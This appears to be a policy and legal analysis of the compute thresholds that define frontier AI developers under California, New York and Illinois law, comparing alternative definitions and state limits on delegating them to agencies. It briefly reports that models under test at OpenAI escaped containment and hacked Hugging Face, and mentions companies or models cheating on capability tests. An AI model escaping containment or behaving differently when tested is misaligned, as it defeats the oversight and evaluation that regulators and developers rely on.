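Whether 10^26 is too high or too low depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the developers with the largest training runs should rise as runs grow, while one meant to pick out models that can do serious harm should fall as training becomes more efficient. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon could still do so two years later, when dozens of models are larger, but a threshold that had risen with the largest runs would no longer cover it. Better defenses might make the model less dangerous by then, but a regulator can't judge that from the number of larger models.

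California's statute leans toward covering the leaders, but the Assembly committee was concerned about danger when it raised more efficient training. The same threshold serves both aims only as long as the most capable models also have the largest training runs.

In 2026 California's politicians became more concerned about the dangers of AI. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold is based on the harm an incident causes, so no change to the compute threshold would have required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after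 the hack*).

In November the state published recommendations for strengthening the law, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature applied the baseline standards to every company, the compute threshold would matter less, though it might still determine which companies have the heavier duties.

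### What a count of operations leaves out

Distillation can produce a capable model with relatively little counted compute. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and the student 2 × 10^25, the student's own count is below the threshold even though it got much of its ability from a model above it. The state laws count compute used for later modifications toward a model's total, but they don't specify clearly whether a student's total includes its teacher's.

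Fine-tuning another developer's model typically takes less than 1 percent of the operations used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24, under a thirtieth of the 3 × 10^25 threshold that SB 1047 would have set for fine-tuned models.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem. The state laws count all of its operations equally, though some add much more ability than others. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). The paper responded to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, Kaplan's counterpart at OpenAI, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the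 loss measures how badly it predicts.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different data and ran the tests under different settings, so small differences mean little. But pretraining, the first stage of training, is clearly a poor guide to what a model can do after the second stage, reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. The state thresholds don't create that incentive, because they count compute from both stages.

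The laws leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. A developer or user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 1 percent of its attempts and a computer can check each solution, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With 500 attempts, it is above 99 percent. None of this changes the model's weights or its training compute.

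In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that extra computation at the time of use could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". But he noted that gains often level off until researchers find a way past the plateau, so a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it.

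Counting the computation used to run a model toward the legal threshold would not work well either, because the total would depend on what each user did with the model, which a developer can't know before release. Ord floated a compromise in which the law would cover all systems above 10^26 operations of pretraining and some systems above a lower figure.

### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold

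Kaplan's article also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably less. This matters more for the state laws than the figures on loss do. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. In his account, better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, though computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

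According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining, so the comparison with the state threshold is fair on that point. The result could still be different if Anthropic counted each release separately and the law added up the compute for a series of models, each built by further training of the last.

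Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer, because a developer needs only one frontier model to qualify. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's strongest 2026 models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that several of the Claude Opus models used fewer. This affects Anthropic's duties only for individual models.

A company might have one model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and four trained with 8 × 10^25. Only the first is a frontier model, so the company owes a transparency report only for that one. California's definitions of the incidents that companies must report also refer to frontier models, so the company might not have to report the theft of another model's weights.

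During the final bargaining over SB 53, California's legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, this was one of the changes made to satisfy opponents. By late 2026 the exclusion covered most of the models that a leading developer had released that year, though in 2025 it may have looked like a way to spare small, harmless models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its major models anyway, but the state laws don't require them for models below the threshold.

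It is not clear how common this is, because Anthropic is one company and its rivals may train larger models. Still, the disclosure is a reason to doubt the projection of 45 to 148 models above 10^26, which assumed that developers would keep dividing their computing power among models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Anthropic seems to have put more of its growing supply into other things. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The illustrative $160 million run would be less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest presumably pays for serving customers, running experiments and training other models, so outsiders can infer little about the size of any one run from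 total spending.

Regulators would find it hard to check the number from outside, as Nesov's estimates show. Working partly from Anthropic's profit margins on running its models for customers, he had guessed that its Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active weights and were trained on about 120 tokens per weight. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he revised his estimates to about 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per weight, which comes to 7.3 × 10^25. His first estimate, though careful and based on public evidence, was about four times too high, enough to put the models on the wrong side of the legal threshold.

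Access to a company's internal data helps a regulator, but it may still be unable to show the public how it reached its answer. METR's assessors saw internal data at Anthropic, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted evidence. A state office could do the same if developers had to give it the figures in confidence.

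Developers may volunteer more information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how it divides its computing power and said it planned to let outside evaluators check such measures. That would help a regulator understand the industry, but the state laws depend on the total computing power used for each model, which a breakdown by activity doesn't provide.

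### The dispute over compute thresholds

Researchers argued about most of these problems before any of the three states had passed its law. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with ability and risk, that a developer can measure it before there is a finished model to test, and that outsiders could verify it. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but did not think it should determine which safety measures a developer must take.

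The same year, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that hard-coded thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The two sides were closer than those quotations suggest. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect stand-in for risk, and they asked for more research on the trends that should guide updates and on what information regulators need to enforce a threshold. They also thought it was misguided to argue over whether ability tests are better than compute, because a regulator can use both. Hooker objected most strongly to a fixed number. A regulator who could revise the figure often, with good data, would meet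 part of her objection. California, New York and Illinois adopted the version she criticized by writing the number into their statutes.

Work in 2025 mostly tried to repair thresholds. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos called them a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to preselect models that might be dangerous. They were concerned about loopholes such as distillation, the reuse of existing models and heavy computation at the time of use. Careful drafting can close some of these, for example by adding a teacher model's operations to its student model's total. Accounting for general improvements in training methods would be much harder, because a developer who benefits from them has not evaded anything.

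The evidence of 2026 supports Hooker's view of how the relationship between compute and ability changes over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about fifteen months. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have already advanced the frontier. The same evidence weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify the compute figure, at least when they have no access to the company's records. Their point about timing has held up, since a developer can still work out from its plans whether a run will exceed the threshold, which it can't do by testing a finished model.

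The argument for using compute as a first filter is harder to judge. The state laws use it largely that way, because most of the duties it triggers are to assess risks and to publish or report information. A filter is useful when someone also checks the models that fall below the threshold. The state laws don't require this, because those models trigger no report from which a regulator could learn that one was dangerous.

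Heim and Koessler considered one refinement, *effective compute*, "highly promising". It adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method, so 5 × 10^25 operations with a method twice as efficient as the reference would count as 10^26. This would account for improvements in training methods, which a plain count misses. To apply it, a regulator would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, which developers keep even more secret than the number of operations.

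## Whether a better definition would need less revision

Regulators could define frontier developers by money, by what their models can do, or by how close they are to the leaders, instead of by counting operations. California's Department of Technology would have to weigh any change against SB 53's five considerations, which include early certainty for developers, simplicity and outside verification.

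Most of the considerations SB 53 lists concern how easy a definition is to apply in the year a legislature adopts it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) proposed four more in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the working group's draft: how closely a measure tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is, and whether it stays accurate as technology changes. SB 53's list roughly covers clarity but not evasion. The stated purpose of the yearly review is to keep up with technology, but nothing on the list favors a definition that would last longer.

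### Revenue and training cost

Revenue is the easiest measure to apply. An official needs a company's accounts for the last calendar year and a list of its affiliates. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and a state can require the others to supply theirs. A revenue threshold also goes out of date slowly. With inflation at 3 percent a year, $500 million loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years, while a compute threshold can drift by far more than that in a single year.

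But revenue is a poor guide to what a company is training. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. Once it does have sales, the state laws would not count them until the following year. On its own, a revenue test would also cover supermarkets and banks. The three states avoid this by applying the test only to companies above the compute threshold.

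The first version of the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, used dollars differently, setting a threshold of $100 million in compute costs for each model. The company assessed the cost itself. Since cost is operations multiplied by a price, an outsider who can't learn the number of operations can't check the cost either.

As with the same test in SB 1047, falling prices can remove a model from the law's coverage. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, the illustrative $160 million run would cost about $123 million after one year and $95 million after two. The first RAISE Act would then no longer have covered an equally capable model.

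A dollar threshold meant to cover dangerous models goes out of date faster than a compute threshold, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of training a model with a given ability. But a dollar threshold stays current longer if the aim is to find the companies that invest most in training, because the compute it allows rises as chips get cheaper.

Developers could also avoid a cost test by counting only part of their spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that rules that cover only the final training run, or leave out discarded attempts, would let developers omit large parts of their work. A company might spend $300 million on experiments and failed runs, then $90 million on the run that produces the model. If the rule covered only that final run, the model's reported cost would be $90 million.

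New York's first text addressed a loophole in the current laws by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) also shows that the spending test for a "large developer" used a running total, which never falls, so a company would have stayed covered even if it stopped training large models. New York dropped both provisions when it adopted California's definitions.

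### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. They begin with what happened after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Many people expected OpenAI's next leading model to be much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI instead released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

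They also list questions that any legal count of operations has to settle. Does the computation used to generate synthetic training data count? What about a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? If a frontier model discovers a more efficient design, does a small model built on that design also count as a frontier model? A regulator could answer all of these, but two states could answer them differently, so a model might be above 10^26 operations in New York and below it in California even though both laws use the same threshold.

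Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would then apply to the whole company. It might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found in any model it was training, storing or running, and nobody would need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A regulator could also look at risks that don't come from any single model, such as weak protection for algorithmic secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

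Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators watch the bank itself.

They argue that the companies at the frontier and their spending change more slowly than the models, and that legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily. Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, makes a similar point from the regulator's side. He counts at most four public revisions to Anthropic's safety policy in a period when the company released more than four systems and changed many of them repeatedly. His argument is about what outsiders should examine, though, not which companies a law should cover.

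The claim about spending is doubtful. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent less than half of the $1 billion threshold on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its yearly pace was about 40 times the threshold. The comparison is rough because some of the money pays for serving customers. Still, an outdated spending threshold does less harm than an outdated compute threshold, because it still covers the leading developers and errs by also covering more of the companies behind them. A legislature could probably correct that every few years without much risk in between.

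An obvious way to evade the law is to split research spending among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to handle such arrangements, for example by treating banks under common control as one group, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would stand out. Disputing what counts as AI research may be easier. A company could book some of it as product engineering, or argue that its work falls outside the sample definition, which refers to abilities comparable to "typical human cognition". Public accounts don't usually separate AI research from other research, so the state would need an auditor or a right to see the books.

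A more serious objection, also raised in the debate over SB 53, is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend little. Bommasani and colleagues add that a test based on head count could miss even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But they are criticizing "customary" measures that ignore how the AI industry works, and spending on AI research is not one of those. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute, combined with other measures, to company-level tests. They argue that frontier models are a distinct problem because of the models themselves, not who made them. Both documents appeared before the Carnegie paper, so neither assesses the $1 billion test.

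Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of the objection. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They suggest investing heavily in defenses. How much this matters depends on how quickly methods spread from the leading companies, but at the efficiency rates estimated so far, it could matter within a few years.

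They are also open to a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 operations would make a developer subject to duties covering everything it does. The three state laws only partly match this approach, since several of their duties apply only to frontier models.

### Testing what a model can do

American law already contains thresholds that depend on testing a product. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of children's products, whose accessible parts may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. That rule works because laboratories agree on how to measure lead, but evaluators have no comparable agreement on how to measure whether a model can help build a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they use different scoring rules and different assumptions about how harm would occur. It also notes that the worst behavior found in testing is only a lower bound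 on what a system could do. A low score therefore can't prove that a model should be exempt from the law.

A capability threshold should need little revision, because expert help with a biological weapon is about as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026. The tests will need much more, because questions leak into training data and people find better ways to draw out what a model can do. A state office that adopted this definition would have to maintain a set of tests instead of revising one number, which is harder work.

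A developer also can't know a model's score before the model exists, and dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a bad result triggers regulation, companies have a reason not to look for one. Companies might also cheat, which Brundage calls "the Volkswagen problem", after the cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. But outsiders can rerun a test on a released model, which they can't do with a training run.

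Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition and keep it current. States could copy the definition, which would relieve their small regulators of the technical work, but the proposal depends on Congress.

### A threshold that moves with the leaders

A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, updates automatically. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If someone then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26.

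A threshold tied to the largest training runs would make a company's legal position depend on its rivals' runs, which they may keep secret. A company could begin a run above the threshold and finish below it because a rival had trained a larger model in the meantime. The regulator could fix the threshold for the whole year by publishing a figure each January, but a leading company that concealed its largest run would still keep the threshold low for everyone else.

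Other versions compare performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Applying these definitions doesn't require secret compute figures, and anyone can check whether a released model meets them. But they depend on the pace of progress. If AI stopped improving for a year, no new model would outperform the year-old ones, so none would count as frontier under the Forum's definition, however dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this weakness and suggests adding separate tests for particular dangers, since a specialized model can be dangerous and still do badly on general tests.

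### Combining the tests

Whether a definition that combines two tests lasts longer than either test alone depends on how lawmakers join them. If the law covers only companies that meet both tests, as in the three state laws, a company can escape coverage because one test is outdated. If meeting either test is enough, the second can still cover a company that the first misses, but the law will also cover more companies that pose little risk.

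The EU's AI Act uses a third arrangement. Crossing its threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and Maldonado explains that the developer can rebut it by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This suits a small office in that the developer has to produce the evidence, though someone still has to judge it. Arnold and Bernardo also favor using compute as a first filter, followed by tests of ability, and suggest procedures for exempting models that prove harmless in use.

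The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would combine thresholds for compute, revenue and expenditure. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Commerce Department official could raise all three by rule. That would help as training runs and budgets grow, but raising the thresholds would not extend coverage to a cheap model that has become dangerous.

The table rates the main candidate definitions against SB 53's five considerations and adds a column on durability. Consulting stakeholders is something the department must do rather than a quality of a definition, so the stakeholder column records the response so far.

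| Definition | Federal or international match | Stakeholder response | Early certainty | Simplicity | Outside verification | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partial | Accepted mainly as a first filter | Good | Fair | Poor | A year or two |
| Company revenue | Poor | Trade groups object to judging by size | Good | Good | Good | About a decade |
| Training cost | Poor | New York dropped it | Fair | Fair | Poor | A year or two |
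| AI research spending | Poor unless the FRONTIER Act passes | Divided | Good | Fair | Fair, with an audit | A few years |
| Measured abilities | Partial | Newsom wanted rules based on actual risk | Poor | Poor | Fair | The level lasts, the tests do not |
| Share of the largest run | Poor | Little so far | Poor, unless the state publishes a yearly figure | Fair | Poor | Adjusts itself, given good data |
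| Compute, then ability tests | Good, as in the EU | Favorable among researchers | Fair | Poor | Fair | Longer than compute alone |

Revenue does best on the statutory list, though it can't identify an AI developer alone. Research spending is the strongest candidate for a state that wants to revise its definition rarely and accepts that small, efficient developers will not be covered. The department could recommend covering companies that meet either the compute test or a spending test. That would keep the present law's early certainty about who is covered, and would also cover a rich company whose models had become too efficient to reach the 10^26 compute threshold.

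### One company under several definitions

Suppose a company has $5 billion in revenue and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. It has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 6 × 10^25. At the earlier illustrative price, the larger model cost about $480 million in compute and the smaller about $96 million. The largest known training run took 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Definition | Covers the company? | Covers the smaller model? | Covers the company if it never trained the larger model? |
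|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | Yes, as a large frontier developer | No | No |
| First RAISE Act | Yes | Only if the company distilled it from a frontier model | Only if it distilled the smaller model from someone else's frontier model, and then not as a large developer |
| $500 million in revenue, for any AI developer | Yes | Through duties on the company | Yes |
| $1 billion in AI research spending | Yes | Through duties on the company | Yes |
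| Measured abilities | If either model passes the threshold | If it passes the threshold | If the smaller model passes the threshold |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU presumption at 10^25 | Yes | Yes, unless the company rebuts it | Yes, unless the company rebuts it |

The last column shows how much the state laws depend on a single large run. The order in which the company trained the models also matters. If it trained the smaller one a year later, when its methods were six times as efficient, 6 × 10^25 operations would achieve what took 3.6 × 10^26 the year before, and the smaller model would probably be more capable. If its methods were only three times as efficient, the smaller model would be weaker. In the sixfold case, the company would have owed a transparency report when it released the older model but would owe none for the newer, stronger one.

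## Whether a legislature may let an agency redefine who is regulated

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois can change their own definitions of a frontier developer by passing a bill. Giving an agency that power is harder, because the definition determines which companies the law binds, and state constitutions leave basic policy choices to legislatures. The delegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking a legislature may hand to an agency or a private body.

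In all three states, a carefully drafted provision letting an agency change the definitions would very likely survive a court challenge, but none of the three AI laws contains one. DIGIT's general power to make rules in New York probably does not let it change the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Why the federal test does not bind the states

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court lets Congress leave discretion to an agency if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" that makes clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The test is lenient, and the Court last used it to strike down a federal statute in 1935.

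The Supreme Court set out the current federal position in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), decided 6-3. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications carriers and spends it on service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress described the services the FCC may fund as an "evolving level" that the agency must set periodically as technology advances. The challenger, Consumers' Research, argued that this let the FCC redefine the program as it saw fit.

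Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, thought Congress could hardly avoid telling the FCC to let the program evolve as technology changed. If Congress had promised a landline in every home, the program would be useless by now. Congress still limited the FCC to funding services that were essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers, though the services that met those criteria could change.

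A state could treat frontier AI the same way, by writing down what makes a model worth regulating and letting an agency turn that into a number. The comparison is imperfect because judging whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe takes much more discretion than counting telephone subscribers. Congress had also already settled which companies had to pay, leaving the FCC to decide which services to subsidize, whereas an agency that redefines "frontier developer" decides who has legal duties.

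The three dissenters, led by Justice Neil Gorsuch, read the criteria as factors the FCC had to consider but did not have to follow. Kagan answered that Congress had made them part of the definition, so every funded service had to meet all of them. A legislature can avoid that argument by writing that a definition "must" meet its criteria, instead of telling the agency to consider them.

The federal nondelegation doctrine does not bind state legislatures. It rests on Article I of the Constitution, which concerns Congress, and the Supreme Court held in *Dreyer v. Illinois* (1902) that each state decides for itself how to divide power among its branches. State judges may borrow the federal test, but they apply their own constitutions, and some are stricter.

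### California and Illinois

California's leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), concerned a number that could change after the law passed. A proposed ordinance in Alhambra would have paid the city's firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Opponents said this let outsiders set Alhambra's wages. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether lawmakers had resolved the fundamental policy questions themselves and had made sure that the policy would work as they intended. The ordinance itself set the policy of parity with Los Angeles. Los Angeles also had good reason not to set wages too high, because it had to pay them too.

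A threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run has the same structure, since the legislature chooses the policy and the figure depends on other people's conduct. But the safeguard is weaker, because the developers with the largest runs are subject to the law and can keep the size of those runs secret.

In *Clean Air Constituency v. State Air Resources Board* (1974), the same court ruled that a fuel shortage did not entitle the board to postpone a program to fit older cars with pollution controls. The Legislature had given the board its powers in order to clean the air, and putting fuel supplies first was a choice for the Legislature. By the same reasoning, an agency with power to update a threshold in response to risk could not raise it to stop AI companies from leaving the state.

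*Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017) allowed broader delegation. It upheld a law that lets a mediator write the terms of a first contract when a farm employer and a union fail to agree, and then lets the state board impose them. The Legislature had listed factors for the mediator to weigh, such as the employer's finances and pay at comparable farms, and both the board and the courts could review the result.

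After *Gerawan*, California's Legislature would run little legal risk by giving the Department of Technology power to make rules on the three definitions. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department now only gives advice, but the section already sets an aim for each definition and lists five considerations. The Legislature would mainly need to change "make recommendations" to "adopt regulations".

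Illinois has a more specific test. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the state's insurance director write a standard fire insurance policy. The court held that a legislature must identify the persons and activities potentially subject to regulation, the harm it wants to prevent, and the general means the agency may use to prevent it.

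The AI law already identifies the harm and the means of preventing it, since the Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars and listed the duties that are supposed to reduce it. Definitions matter for the other requirement, that the legislature identify the persons and activities "potentially" subject to regulation. If the legislature let the state's emergency management agency "update the definitions as appropriate", nobody could tell from the statute which companies might be covered, and the grant of authority would be at risk of being struck down. Because the requirement covers those "potentially" subject to regulation, the legislature could instead name a wide class, such as everyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^24 operations, and let the agency choose who within that class has duties.

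### New York's four factors

New York's courts are the most likely of the three to strike down an agency's rule. The leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The state's Public Health Council had a general power to deal with matters affecting public health. After the legislature had repeatedly failed to pass a law on indoor smoking, the council used that power to restrict smoking in many kinds of indoor public places, exempting some businesses for economic reasons unrelated to health. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that the council had overstepped its authority.

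Judge Bellacosa dissented in *Boreali v. Axelrod*, pointing to the council's thorough record and careful public procedure, and to the majority's concession that a legislature may delegate in broad terms. Anyone defending a broad grant of authority to a technical office will make much the same argument.

Courts now ask four questions about a rule:

- Did the agency make value judgments between broad policy goals, or only weigh costs and benefits under guidelines the legislature had set?
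- Did it fill in the details of the legislature's policy, or write its own rules on a clean slate?
- Had the legislature tried and failed to agree on the issue?
- Did the agency use special expertise?

In *NYC C.L.A.S.H.* (2016), the New York Court of Appeals called *Boreali* the "touchstone" for these disputes and upheld a smoking ban in parts of the state's parks. In 2014 it had struck down a New York City health board's limit on the size of sugary drinks. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), it upheld only part of a set of rules on executive pay at health-care providers. It allowed a cap on how much state money could go to executives but rejected a separate cap that also counted private money, because the legislature's policy concerned the use of public funds.

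The most useful precedent for DIGIT involves its parent agency, the Department of Financial Services. *Matter of Independent Ins. Agents & Brokers of N.Y., Inc.* (Singas, 2022) upheld a department rule that makes insurance agents act in a customer's best interest. The department first regulated recommendations about annuities, then extended the rule to life insurance in 2018. The court found that the legislature had stated its objectives and given the department authority over insurance agents' conduct, that the rule filled in details, that no bill on the subject had failed, and that the department had studied the earlier rule for more than a decade. It also stressed that the four factors are flexible and that judges should not simply count them.

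### Could DIGIT lower the threshold to 10^25?

Suppose DIGIT issues a rule in March 2027 that lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. A company with $2 billion in revenue, whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations, becomes a large frontier developer on the day the rule takes effect. Until it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of DIGIT's costs, it may not develop, deploy or operate that model in New York, and DIGIT can, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day. The company asks a court to annul the rule.

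DIGIT's lawyers would start with section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the current RAISE Act. Section 1429 authorizes the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", and the definitions are among those provisions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the grant as "broad". The legislature also declared that it wanted developers to take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks.

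The lawyers' best argument would rest on training efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10^25 operations in March 2027 achieve about what 10^26 did in December 2025, when Governor Hochul signed the first version of the Act. DIGIT could say that it was preserving the legislature's choice as the technology changed.

The company would answer that a number leaves nothing to implement. Under section 1420 the defined terms "shall have the following meanings", and the meaning of "frontier model" includes a figure, with no reference to any rule that might change it. Other sections point the same way:

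- Section 1425 limits the whole article to frontier models, so a rule about smaller models would reach past the law's own scope.
- Section 1422 tells the office to send legislators "recommended updates to this article", which suggests that updating the article is the legislators' job.
- The same section lets the office designate equivalent federal reporting standards by regulation, under detailed conditions. When legislators wanted a rule to alter what the Act requires, they said so and set limits.
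- Section 1429 goes on to mention additional reporting and publication requirements. It concerns what companies disclose, and has nothing on which companies must disclose it.

The legislative history also supports the company's position. When Hochul signed the first version, she objected in a memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed her objection by aligning New York's law with California's, and a threshold of 10^25 would undo that alignment.

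The *Boreali* factors support the same conclusion, though less strongly. A threshold ten times lower is projected to cover about twice as many models in 2028, and it would make some companies that now pay nothing help fund DIGIT. Whether the added safety justifies this is a value judgment, and the Act contains no guideline for making it. If DIGIT exempted open-source developers to reduce the burden, it would look more like the Public Health Council, which made economic exemptions.

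DIGIT could fairly argue that it had not written on a clean slate, because it had changed one figure in a detailed law rather than written its own code. But legislators had already set that figure, choosing 10^26 in the first version and again in the amendment. The usual concern under *Boreali* is that an agency has acted where legislators could not agree. Overruling a decision they had made, as DIGIT would be doing here, is worse.

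Expertise is DIGIT's strongest factor in principle, because working out how efficiency gains affect a threshold is technical work. But DIGIT had one full-time employee in September 2026, while the insurance department had ten years of experience behind its rule.

The company would very likely win, and a court might not need to apply the four factors, because an agency's rule cannot contradict the statute it implements.

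DIGIT can still affect which models are covered by deciding which operations count. Suppose a model's final training used 8 × 10^25 operations, and the developer used another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to generate synthetic training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 if all of this counts as training, and 8 × 10^25 if only the final training does. The Act does not settle which total applies, so a rule that did would fill a gap. The insurance department did something similar in 2018, when it defined "suitable" after finding that the industry disagreed about its meaning.

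A rule that added a teacher model's operations to its student's total would be riskier. The first version of the Act covered models distilled from frontier models, but legislators dropped that provision, and a developer would argue that DIGIT was restoring it.

DIGIT could also require developers to report the compute behind each model, including models they believe fall below the threshold. Without those figures it cannot tell which models the law covers, so the rule would plainly help to implement the definition. The sentence on additional reporting says the office "may consider" such requirements, and a developer could argue that this does not allow DIGIT to impose them. The general power to make rules probably answers that objection. The figures would also give DIGIT evidence for its yearly recommendations.

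### Whether SB 1047's grant would have done better

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), addressed the problem that would invalidate DIGIT's rule. From 2027, its definition of a covered model referred directly to "computing power determined by the Government Operations Agency", so an agency that set the figure at 10^25 would have been carrying out the statute.

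The bill also stated the figure's purpose, which was to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something of comparable severity. It limited the agency to two numbers, one for newly trained models and one for fine-tuned ones. Those provisions would satisfy *Kugler* and *Gerawan* without much difficulty.

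It would probably have met the other states' tests. For Illinois, the $100 million cost test identified who an initial training threshold might cover, since the agency could not reach a cheaper model. The bill also named the harm and the means. In New York, the agency would have been applying a policy legislators had already set, which answers the most serious objections under *Boreali*.

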